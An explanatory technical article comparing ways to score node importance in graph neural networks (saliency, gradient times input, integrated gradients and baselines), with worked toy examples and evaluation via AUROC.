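# Scoring node importance in graph neural networks: saliency, integrated gradients, Shapley sampling and attention weights compared

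## Setting up: the graph model, the output to explain and the node score

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph consists of nodes, links between them (edges), and a list of numbers for each node (its features). Chemists use GNNs to predict whether a molecule will bind to a protein, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and the features record which words each paper contains. A trained GNN returns a prediction but doesn't identify which nodes the prediction depended on. An explainer is a procedure that takes the trained model and one input graph and assigns each node a number, called the node score. The score should be large when the prediction depended heavily on that node.

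Four explainers are common in the literature. Saliency measures the gradient of the output at each node. Integrated gradients (IG) averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. Shapley sampling adds nodes in random orders and records how much the output changes. Attention weights are coefficients that some GNNs already compute during prediction. The four often rank the nodes of the same graph differently, partly because the methods differ and partly because of earlier decisions, such as which output to explain and how to reduce many numbers per node to one.

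### Message passing and the receptive field

Node features are often one-hot, meaning a row of zeros with a single 1 that marks a category. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of molecular GNNs with hand-set weights, gives each atom 110 features. These form two one-hot blocks, one for the chemical element and one for the number of attached hydrogens, so exactly two of the 110 numbers equal 1.

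What the network does with these features follows a scheme that Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, distilled from at least eight earlier models. Each node v holds a representation h_v, which starts out as its features. In one round of message passing, every neighbour w sends v a message, the network adds the messages up, and an update function combines the total with v's old representation:

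m_v = Σ M(h_v, h_w, e_vw), summed over the neighbours w of v

new h_v = U(h_v, m_v)

Here e_vw stands for the features of the edge, if it has any. M and U are learned functions, and all nodes share them.

Each such round is one layer. After the first layer, a node's representation depends on its immediate neighbours. After the second, it also depends on their neighbours, because the immediate neighbours' representations already include information from them. With K layers, a node's features can influence representations at most K steps away. The set of nodes that can influence a given node is its receptive field, and the size of this field has to fit the task. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) tested explainers on a graph of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them "infected", where a node's label depends on its distance from the nearest infected node.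 This version of the task requires telling apart only distances of zero, one or two, and three or more, so two layers are enough. An earlier version with longer distances used four layers.

Three architectures come up repeatedly, and they differ mainly in how they weight the messages:

- The graph convolutional network (GCN), from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, multiplies each message by a fixed coefficient that depends only on how many edges the two nodes have.
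- The graph isomorphism network (GIN), from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, adds the neighbours' representations up unweighted, adds a multiple of the node's own, and passes the total through a small neural network.
- The graph attention network (GAT), from Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, computes each coefficient from the representations of the two nodes and normalises, so that the coefficients entering a node sum to one.

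The choice between adding and averaging affects what a network can detect. Xu and colleagues point out that a sum can preserve how many neighbours of each kind a node has, while a mean preserves only their proportions and a maximum only which kinds are present. For example, a network that takes the plain mean over neighbours cannot distinguish an atom with two carbon neighbours from one with four.

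### Node-level and graph-level predictions

In a node-level task, such as assigning a topic to one paper in a citation network, the prediction comes from that node's final representation. An explainer scores the other nodes for their influence on that prediction. Any node outside the receptive field should get a score of zero, since changing its features cannot alter the output.

A graph-level task, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic, also needs a readout. This combines the final representations of all nodes into a single vector or number, usually by summing, averaging or taking the maximum. The result must not depend on the order of the nodes, because the numbering of atoms in a file is arbitrary. With a readout, every node can in principle affect the output, both through its own final representation and through those of the nodes that received its messages. The score is for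 the input node, so it should cover both routes. A score for the node's final representation would be different, because after several layers that representation also contains information about other nodes.

### Which output to explain

A classifier usually produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. An explainer needs a single number to explain, called the target output, which can be either the logit or the probability of a class. The two choices do not always give the same ranking of nodes.

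Take a model with two classes and one logit z, where the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The chain rule gives

∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂x

for every feature x. Within one graph the factor p(1 − p) is the same for all nodes, so the gradient of the probability and the gradient of the logit rank the nodes identically. Across graphs the sizes are not comparable: the factor is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.001 when p = 0.999. Methods that evaluate the model at more than one input, as IG and Shapley sampling do, lose even the guarantee within one graph, because the factor changes from input to input.

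With three or more classes the difference goes deeper. The probability of class c depends on the rival logits too, and its gradient is

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σ p_k · ∂z_k/∂x), summed over all classes k.

A node that raises every logit by the same amount affects the logit of class c but not its probability. Either is a valid output to explain, but a comparison between explainers should use the same one throughout. Published papers differ in which they use. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) explain the probability of binding in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, while Matuszek and colleagues explain the raw output. Longa and colleagues define their importance scores on the class score before the softmax (the step that produces probabilities) but test them on the probability, so the scores and the test refer to different quantities.

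We also have to choose whether to explain the class the model predicted or one class fixed in advance for every molecule, such as "binds". In a two-class model the other class has probability 1 − p, so switching classes reverses the sign of every signed gradient, IG or Shapley score without changing its size. For a molecule predicted not to bind, an atom that pushed towards binding has a positive score if we explain "binds" and a negative score if we explain the predicted class. McCloskey and colleagues fix the class in advance. When their labelling rule requires a chemical group to be absent, they multiply the scores by −1 before checking whether that group stands out. Longa and colleagues keep only correctly classified examples, for which the predicted and true classes are the same.

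Attention weights are computed without a target output, so they are the same whichever class is being explained.

### From many numbers to one per node

A gradient method produces one number for each feature of each node, which makes 110 per atom in the WOMBAT models. Three ways of reducing them to one are in common use. Longa and colleagues describe taking the largest magnitude. Matuszek and colleagues sum the absolute values. One can also sum the signed values, so that positive and negative contributions cancel. The choice can reorder the nodes completely, as three invented nodes with three features each show:

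| Node | Values per feature | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6, −0.5, 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| R | 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The signed sum ranks them Q, R, P, the sum of absolute values ranks them Q, P, R, and the largest magnitude ranks them P, R, Q. With one-hot features, the problem is smaller for methods that multiply by the feature value, because at most two of an atom's 110 products can be nonzero. A bare gradient isn't multiplied by the feature value, so it can be large for "this atom is nitrogen" even on a carbon atom.

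Some explainers score edges, and attention weights are themselves edge scores. To get node scores, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, 2020) split each edge's score equally between its two nodes, and McCloskey and colleagues do the same with scores for pairs of atoms. An equal split keeps the total unchanged, which is convenient for IG because its scores add up to a known quantity. Matuszek and colleagues give each node the full sum of its edges' scores, reasoning that an edge inside a chemical group always has both ends inside it. Longa and colleagues average the scores of a node's edges.

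Halving the edge scores doesn't change a ranking built from them alone, but averaging them instead of summing can. Suppose one node has four edges that score 0.2 each, and another has a single edge that scores 0.5. The first node ranks higher if we sum the scores (0.8 against 0.5) but lower if we average them (0.2 against 0.5). If an edge-based explainer tends to rank highly connected nodes at the top, the choice between summing and averaging is the first thing to check.

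### Faithful and plausible scores

Node scores can be judged on two different properties, faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language models whose terms are now used well beyond that field. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. In graph research, plausible usually means that the scores match the nodes that are important according to experts or the task definition.

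An experiment by McCloskey and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. They relabelled a dataset of molecules for a protein called ADRB2, counting a molecule as a binder if it contained both a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain ending in a positively charged nitrogen, NH2+. This gave 934 positives and 14,290 negatives. A GNN trained on these labels classified the held-out molecules perfectly. A chemist who knows the rule would expect high scores on the ring, the chain and the nitrogen, but the IG scores consistently highlighted only the nitrogen group.

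The scores look wrong because the model had not learned the full rule. The charged nitrogen correlated with the full pattern closely enough in this dataset that the network could do without the rest. When the researchers changed one binder slightly so that it no longer satisfied the rule, the predicted probability of binding fell only from 0.999 to 0.995. The scores were therefore implausible but, as far as this check goes, faithful. The check shows only that the model did not need the part that changed, and it leaves the scores of the other atoms untested. McCloskey and colleagues state that they assume IG is faithful.

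Such shortcuts are to be expected. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) divides a graph into a causal part, which determines the label, and a spurious part, which only correlates with it, and notes that the spurious part is often easier to learn. The paper calls the nodes of the causal part "relevant". If a model has learned the shortcut, a faithful explainer will therefore give its highest scores to nodes that are irrelevant in this sense.

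Odd scores can also expose a flaw in the architecture. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied IG to a drug-screening network and found that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores, although they were bonded to different atoms. This happened because the network did not fully mix atom features with atom-pair features.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-made labels. They argue that people who could tell how the model works would not need the explanation, and that an explainer should handle wrong predictions as well as right ones. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and imagine a judge who mistakes a convincing explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's real reasoning. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter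 of degree, since any summary of a model loses something. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues use "faithfulness" for whether an explainer's accuracy falls when the model gets worse, which is neither of the two meanings above.

### AUROC on five nodes

Most benchmarks use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare scores with a set of relevant nodes. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen relevant node has a higher score than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with a tie counting as half.

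Suppose a graph has five nodes. Two are relevant, with scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three are irrelevant, with scores 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of a relevant and an irrelevant node. The relevant node scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, a fully reversed one gives 0, and giving every node the same score gives 0.5.

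The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 on the relevant nodes and 0.49 on the rest also give a perfect 1, though someone who didn't know which nodes were relevant could hardly tell where to set the threshold. Matuszek and colleagues make this point about their own benchmark. They also leave out molecules in which every atom is relevant, because the AUROC is undefined when there are no irrelevant atoms to compare against.

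A molecule may contain the motif (the small subgraph that determines the label) more than once, and benchmarks differ in how they handle this. McCloskey and colleagues score the explanation against every combination of the copies and keep the best result, so an explainer that marks one of two benzene rings can still score 1. Matuszek and colleagues count the atoms of all copies as relevant, so the same explainer can score much lower.

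In the ADRB2 experiment the average AUROC was 0.11, far below chance. The pattern has nine atoms: six in the ring, two in the chain and the nitrogen. If the nitrogen outranked every atom outside the pattern and the other eight ranked below all of them, the AUROC would be 1/9, or 0.11. The match may be a coincidence, since the published figure is an average over many molecules, but the example shows how the AUROC can be very low without the explainer failing. AUROC against the motif measures plausibility, as Longa and colleagues note. It measures faithfulness only when we know independently that the model uses the motif, as with hand-set weights. Tests that remove nodes and measure the output don't require a list of relevant nodes.

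### A toy model

A small example makes it possible to work out the scores by hand. Three nodes a, b and c have one feature each, with values x_a = 1, x_b = 1 and x_c = 0.5. All three send their feature as a message to a target node, whose own feature is 0 and so adds nothing. The output at the target node is the sum of the features, capped at 1:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − (x_a + x_b + x_c))

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Here the sum is 2.5, the term inside the ReLU is −1.5, and the output is 1. The model has one layer and makes a node-level prediction. It has a single output and one feature per node, so there is no class to choose and no need to combine several feature scores into a node score. Matuszek and colleagues use the same device in one of their readouts to keep the output from exceeding 1, so the cap is not purely artificial. With the other features at zero, a or b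 alone would give an output of 1, and c alone would give 0.5.

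## Computing saliency

Saliency is the size of the gradient of the target output with respect to a node's features. A forward pass first computes the target output f from the graph. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from the output back to the input to compute ∂f/∂x_vj, the rate at which f changes with feature j of node v. The weights stay fixed, unlike in training. The last step reduces each node's derivatives to one number. A single backward pass covers every feature of every node, so scoring a graph of 1,000 nodes takes two passes through the network, whereas removing the nodes one at a time would take about 1,000 passes.

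### From pixels to nodes

The method comes from image classification. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier with class score w·x + b, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Near any given image, a linear function approximates the nonlinear class score of a deep network, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. A small change to a pixel moves the score most where the gradient is largest in magnitude. A colour pixel has three values, so the paper uses the largest magnitude among the three derivatives.

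Two papers from 2019 brought the method to graphs. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) used the squared Euclidean norm of a node's derivatives. *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) set negative derivatives to zero before taking the norm. *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues, 2023) averaged the absolute values instead, because a norm gives extra weight to a few large derivatives.

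The sum and the average of absolute values rank nodes in the same order, because every node has the same number of features. The norm and its square also give the same order. The sum, the norm and the maximum can disagree. Suppose one atom has a single derivative of 1 and 109 of zero, while another has 110 derivatives of 0.01. The second atom ranks first by the sum (1.1 against 1), but the first atom ranks first by the norm (1 against about 0.1) and by the maximum (1 against 0.01). The maximum depends on only one feature, while the sum adds up many tiny derivatives, most of them for features that the atom doesn't have.

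All three discard the sign. An atom that pushes the prediction towards "binds" gets the same score as one that pushes equally hard against it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) leaves saliency out of its comparison for this reason. The version from Pope and colleagues keeps some sign information, but a node with only negative derivatives scores zero, however heavily the model relies on it. Keeping every sign wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a negative derivative for the feature "this atom is nitrogen" tells us little about how a carbon atom affected the prediction.

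Other variants change the backward pass or repeat it. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added, because saliency maps of images tend to look noisy. On three citation networks, Llorente and colleagues found almost no difference between saliency, SmoothGrad and two variants that treat negative gradients differently. They suggest that such differences build up over many layers, whereas their GNNs had only two.

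### What the graph does to the gradient

A linear GCN makes the effect of the graph easy to see. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, removed the ReLUs between the layers of a GCN and got comparable accuracy on citation and social networks, so the linear case is more than a toy. Their model includes self-loops, which are edges from each node to itself that carry part of its own representation into the next layer. If node v has d_v neighbours, the normalised adjacency matrix S has the entries

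S_tv = 1/√((d_t + 1)(d_v + 1)) if t and v are neighbours or the same node, and 0 otherwise.

Each layer multiplies by S once. With K layers, the logit of class c at target node t is

z = Σ (S^K)_tv · (x_v · θ_c), summed over all nodes v,

where θ_c holds the learned weights for class c, one per feature. The gradient with respect to node v is therefore

∂z/∂x_v = (S^K)_tv · θ_c.

The gradient does not depend on the features x_v. Since θ_c is the same for every node, the sum, the norm and the maximum all give the (t, v) entry of S^K times a constant. The ranking depends only on where the nodes are in the graph, and it is the same for every class.

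Take a path of three nodes, t – u – w, with two layers, one feature per node and a weight of 1. Only w has a nonzero feature:

| Node | Saliency | Feature value | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.417 | 0 | 0 |
| u | 0.340 | 0 | 0 |
| w | 0.167 | 1 | 0.167 |

Saliency ranks w last, even though the whole output comes from w. The ranking is correct as a measure of sensitivity, because a small change at t would move the output more than the same change at w, but it doesn't show which node this output came from.

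A node's score also depends on how many neighbours it has. In a one-layer model, suppose t has two neighbours, one with no other edges and one with nine edges in total. Their scores are 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 and 1/√30 ≈ 0.18, so the well-connected neighbour scores less than half as much as the other, whatever their features are. In a graph-level model that sums over all nodes, a node's score is the sum of its column in S^K. On the path, this gives 0.92 for each end and 1.12 for the middle, so the middle atom of a three-atom chain would rank first even if the model had learned nothing specific about it.

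With ReLUs, features can affect the gradient because they determine which hidden units are switched on. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) studies how much of the positional pattern remains. It defines the influence of one node on another as the sum of the absolute derivatives of the second node's final representation with respect to the first node's features. This is saliency with a whole representation as the target.

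The chain rule splits these derivatives into one term for each path through the network. Each term is a product of averaging coefficients, weights and ReLU derivatives, which are 0 or 1. If all the ReLUs on a path are active with the same probability for every path, the weights and ReLU derivatives contribute a common factor on average. The expected derivative is then this factor times the probability that a K-step random walk from the target ends at the node in question, where each step chooses uniformly among the current node and its neighbours.

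The assumption removes the only way features could matter, so the theorem can't show that they don't. Better evidence comes from a visual comparison on a citation network, where the influence patterns of trained GCNs looked much like random walks. In a densely connected region, such a walk spreads almost evenly within a few steps, so the scores become nearly equal. Benchmarks can hide this by discarding explanations with nearly equal scores, as Longa and colleagues do when the highest and lowest scores differ by less than 0.001.

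Aggregation by maximum causes a different problem. Baldassarre and Azizpour point out that it passes the gradient back only to the largest input. If a person has two sick contacts and either would have been enough to infect them, one contact can get all the credit. Baldassarre and Azizpour also note that no gradient reaches an edge without features, even when the outcome depends on whether that edge exists.

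### Neighbours with zero saliency

The role of edges also explains a result that Llorente and colleagues reported in 2023. They trained two-layer GCNs and GATs on the citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, with and without self-loops. For each classified node, they deleted every neighbour with a nonzero saliency score and checked whether the predicted class stayed the same. They then compared this with deleting all neighbours. If saliency finds every neighbour that matters, the two deletions should have the same effect. Without self-loops, the share of nodes that kept their predicted class was:

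| Dataset | GCN, nonzero saliency deleted | GCN, all deleted | GAT, nonzero saliency deleted | GAT, all deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| CiteSeer | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| PubMed | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

In the GCNs, saliency scored many neighbours exactly zero even though removing them changed the prediction. The gap was much smaller in the GATs and absent on PubMed. With self-loops, the two deletions had the same or almost the same effect in both architectures.

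A node can have zero saliency even when the target node's output depends on it. On the path t – u – w, a two-layer network without self-loops carries features to t only along walks of exactly two steps. These walks start at w or at t itself, never at u. The entries in t's row of the squared normalized adjacency matrix are therefore 0.5 for t, 0 for u and 0.5 for w, so u has zero saliency. But deleting u stops all features from reaching t, because both t's own features and w's travel through u.

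The zero saliency is correct for u's features, since changing them cannot alter the output. But u still affects the output as a link, and deleting u removes that link along with the features. Any method that changes only features will also miss this effect, however it averages or samples. GATs probably do better because their attention coefficients depend on the features of both connected nodes, which gives the gradient a second path to u.

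Llorente and colleagues advise against using gradient-based explainers on GNNs without self-loops. This is sound advice for finding which nodes the model's output depends on, though the evidence comes from two architectures and three datasets of the same kind. The standard GCN has self-loops, so it avoids this particular failure.

### Gradient times input

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value and adds up the products for each node:

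score of v = Σ x_vj · ∂f/∂x_vj, summed over the features j.

Gradient times input takes no more computation than saliency and keeps the sign. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order approximation of the change in output if the input is set to zero. Gradient times input estimates how much the node's actual features contributed to the output, while saliency measures how strongly the output would respond if those features changed slightly.

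An example from Ancona and colleagues shows how gradients differ from the products of gradient and input. Suppose a person's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, and they put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so another dollar should go into the second investment. Multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives $105,000 and $10,000, which explains how much each investment contributes to the final $115,000.

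Terminology varies between papers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on language models, calls the plain gradient "sensitivity" and uses "saliency" only for gradient times input and IG.

In the linear GCN, gradient times input gives node v the score (S^K)_tv · (x_v · θ_c), which is its exact contribution to the logit. On the path with self-loops, the scores therefore match the last column of the table, and w ranks first.

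Baldassarre and Azizpour saw a similar contrast in a trained network that predicted whether a disease would spread to a person. For a healthy person infected by a sick contact, the gradient gave a high score to the person's own initial state, because being sicker at the start would have made them sicker at the end. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which splits the output backwards layer by layer, attributed the prediction to the sick contact and the connection between the two. Ancona and colleagues proved that the variant Baldassarre and Azizpour used equals gradient times input when all the nonlinearities are ReLUs.

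Because of the multiplication, a feature with value zero always scores zero, even when the prediction depends on it. If a model predicts "safe" because nobody nearby is infected, and the data record infection as 1 and health as 0, every healthy neighbour scores zero. Longa and colleagues use one feature for "infected" and another for "healthy", so a healthy node has a nonzero feature that can receive a score. The same graph and labels can therefore give different scores under a different encoding. More generally, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that gradient times input implicitly compares the input with one in which every feature is zero.

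### Saturation

Both scores fail when the output has stopped responding to the input. In the toy model, the features 1, 1 and 0.5 put the sum well above the cap. A small change to any of them leaves the output at 1, so every gradient is 0. Multiplying by the features changes nothing. Below the cap, at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, every gradient is 1:

| Features (a, b, c) | Output | Saliency | Gradient times input |
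|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |

In the second row, saliency gives three nodes the same score even though their contributions differ, while gradient times input gives their exact contributions. In the first row, neither method shows that the three nodes together raised the output from 0 to 1. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this problem with a two-input version of the same network and add that removing one input at a time also fails. In the toy model, removing node a alone leaves a sum of 1.5, so the output is still 1.

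*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* states this objection formally. If an input and a baseline differ in only one feature but produce different outputs, that feature should get a nonzero score. Gradients violate this requirement wherever the function has flattened out.

Explaining the logit instead of the probability avoids the saturation that occurs as probabilities flatten near 0 and 1, but not saturation inside the network. How often internal saturation matters depends on the model. In tests by Matuszek and colleagues, which include models with internal saturation, saliency still did far better than two popular explainers that learn which parts of the graph to keep.

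A small change in the input can also make the scores jump. At features 0.5, 0.3 and 0.19, the output is 0.99 and gradient times input gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.19. If c rises to 0.21, the output rises only to 1, but all three scores drop to zero. IG avoids the jump here because most of the path it averages over lies below the cap.

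## Computing integrated gradients and choosing a baseline

Integrated gradients (IG) deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over many inputs instead of taking it at only one. It needs a baseline, which is an input that stands for "no information", such as the same graph with zeros for all node features. IG moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each feature's average by how much that feature changed. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the score of feature i is

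IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα, integrated from α = 0 to α = 1.

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α is the position on the path, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real graph. A node's score is the sum of its features' scores, keeping their signs. Economists already knew this formula as Aumann–Shapley, a rule for dividing a project's cost among its participants.

### The toy model from a zero baseline

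The toy model outputs the sum of three features, with the sum capped at 1, and the features of a, b and c are 1, 1 and 0.5. At position α on the path from zero, they are α, α and 0.5α, which add up to 2.5α. The sum reaches the cap at α = 0.4. Every gradient is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so the average gradient is 0.4. Multiplying by the features gives scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, whereas saliency and gradient times input both gave zero for all three.

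The scores also no longer jump when the sum crosses the cap. When c rises from 0.19 to 0.21 in the earlier example, the IG scores change only from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.19 to 0.495, 0.297 and 0.208, because the path doesn't reach the cap until α = 0.99.

*GRAFT* (2026) ranks features across a whole dataset instead of nodes in one graph, but its comparison of IG with gradient times input suggests that the averaging matters in trained GNNs too. IG had the higher fidelity score on nine of 11 dataset-architecture pairs and tied on the other two. The gap ranged from small for a GCN on Cora (0.775 against 0.756) to large for a GAT on CiteSeer (0.794 against 0.364). Each pair was trained only once, so the individual gaps are uncertain.

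### Approximating the integral

For most networks the integral has no convenient closed form, so software replaces it with an average over m positions on the path:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ ∂f/∂x_i at α_k, summed over k = 1, …, m.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses the right end of each step, α_k = k/m. Another common choice is the midpoint, α_k = (k − ½)/m. Each position takes one forward and one backward pass, so 50 steps take about 50 times as much computation as saliency.

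With few steps, the error can be large. In the toy model, the only thing that matters is what share of the positions falls below 0.4:

| Positions | Share below 0.4 | Scores (a, b, c) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1 |
| Four midpoints | 2 of 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Four right ends | 1 of 4 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Eight midpoints | 3 of 8 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.188 | 0.938 |

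We can detect these errors without knowing the exact integral, because exact IG scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. This property is called completeness. In the toy model the difference is 1 − 0 = 1, so we can tell from a total of 1.25 that four midpoints are too few. The check needs only one extra evaluation of the model, at the baseline.

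*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, and that a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. It recommends checking the total and adding steps if it is off. This check matters for GNNs because some need many more steps. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) used a version of IG that scores edges and doubled the number of steps until the error fell below 5%, which took between 100 and 6,400 steps depending on the model.

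Scores can be wrong even when their total is correct, because errors can cancel. Suppose a model caps two features at 1 and subtracts the second from the first, and both features are 2.5. The exact scores are 1 and −1. Four midpoints give 1.25 and −1.25, each off by 0.25, but their total is still 0, which is correct. The ranking can also be right when the total is wrong. In the table above, a and b tie and c comes last in every row, because the three nodes share the same gradient and the error therefore scales all their scores by the same factor.

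Adding up signed feature scores to get node scores preserves completeness, but adding up their absolute values, as Matuszek and colleagues do for all their gradient methods, generally does not. We therefore have to check completeness before taking absolute values.

### What the axioms guarantee

Completeness is one of several axioms that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses to justify IG. Another is sensitivity, which gradients violate under saturation. IG satisfies sensitivity because completeness implies that if only one feature differs from the baseline, its attribution must equal the whole change in output.

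Sensitivity guarantees less on graphs than it seems to, because it applies only when a single feature differs from the baseline, and a zero baseline usually changes every node at once. The weaker guarantee that remains is that at least one feature gets a nonzero score if the outputs for the input and the baseline differ (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*).

IG also guarantees a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on. *Null importance* (2026) shows that this holds even if the function is independent of the feature only along the path. It also notes that IG depends only on the function, the input and the baseline, not on the data distribution. IG therefore gives gradients at inputs that could never occur the same weight as gradients at realistic ones.

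The third axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks to get identical scores if they compute the same function, however different their layers and weights are. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that layer-wise relevance propagation does not satisfy this axiom. IG does, because gradients depend only on the function. Two networks compute the same function only if their outputs are equal on all inputs, including those with fractional features, and not just on real graphs.

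Two small models make the difference clear. Let f = x₁x₂ and g = x₁²x₂, where each feature records whether something is present (1) or absent (0). The two models agree on all four possible inputs. Now apply IG at the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, so that both features equal α along the path:

| Model | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ | IG scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | α | α | 1/2, 1/2 |
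| x₁²x₂ | 2α² | α² | 2/3, 1/3 |

The inputs tie in the first model, while x₁ scores well ahead in the second. This doesn't break the axiom, because the models differ at inputs such as (0.5, 0.5), where their outputs are 0.25 and 0.125. When every input is zero or one, though, the models give the same outputs but receive different explanations. The same thing can happen in a full GNN. Matuszek and colleagues built two networks with identical predictions on one-hot molecules but very different IG scores.

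The axioms also narrow the choice of path. Any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives scores that satisfy completeness and implementation invariance. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same values. Averages over several paths can do so too, and Shapley values are one such average. Sarpong and Commey add that each proof of IG's uniqueness considers only a kind of method chosen in advance, so the proofs do not make IG free of assumptions. None of the axioms specifies which baseline to use.

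### Zero features, mean features or a null graph

IG scores explain why the output is f(x) rather than f(x′), so they depend on the baseline x′. Sarpong and Commey show how much this choice matters, using the model x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the two features score 1/2 each. With the baseline (1, 0), they score 0 and 1, because only the second feature changes along the path.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero. A near-zero output isn't enough by itself. For example, someone can alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that a network's score for "elephant" is zero, but attributions computed with that picture as the baseline would partly reflect the alteration.

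Zero features are the usual baseline for graphs. They are easy to justify when the model's output for an all-zero graph is also zero, as it is in the networks of Matuszek and colleagues. As with gradient times input, their main weakness is that a feature with value zero always scores zero. The same problem can arise when a network converts each atom type into a learned vector. In one network that Matuszek and colleagues built, the vector for oxygen was all zeros, identical to the baseline, so IG scored oxygen zero even though the prediction required it.

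A mean baseline sets each feature to its average over the dataset, so the scores measure how a node differs from a typical one. Suppose 80% of all atoms are carbon and 20% are nitrogen, and a linear model adds 2 to the output for each carbon and 1 for each nitrogen. With a zero baseline, a carbon atom scores 2 and a nitrogen atom scores 1. The mean atom is 0.8 carbon and 0.2 nitrogen and contributes 1.8, so with a mean baseline carbon scores 0.2 and nitrogen scores −0.8. Ranking by absolute value now puts nitrogen first, although carbon still has the higher signed score.

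A mean baseline can also bring saturation back. If the average feature in the toy model is 0.5, the baseline features sum to 1.5, which is already above the cap. The whole path then lies in the flat region, and all three nodes score zero.

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, following McCloskey and colleagues, use a null graph as the baseline. It has the same nodes and links as the real molecule, but every atom and bond belongs to an extra category, "unspecified". Along the path, a carbon atom changes from fully unspecified to fully carbon, and its score is the average gradient for "carbon" minus the average gradient for "unspecified". The null graph therefore represents a molecule whose atoms are unknown, rather than one whose atoms have no properties at all, as zero features would.

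A network trained only on real molecules has had no null graphs in its training data, so its output for one is arbitrary. It might predict binding with a probability of 0.95 for a null graph and 0.97 for the real molecule. The scores would then add up to only 0.02 and explain little of why the model predicts binding. To prevent this, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues took 20% of the positive training examples, made a null graph from each, and added these to the training data, labeled positive or negative at random with equal probability. Because these labels are unpredictable, training pushes the network's output for null graphs toward about 0.5. It also discourages the network from treating the bare shape of a positive molecule as evidence for the positive class.

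This gives the scores a clear meaning, because they add up to the difference between the prediction and an undecided 0.5. However, the baseline has to be chosen before training. Applying the method to an existing model requires retraining it, and the retrained model may rely on different nodes than the original.

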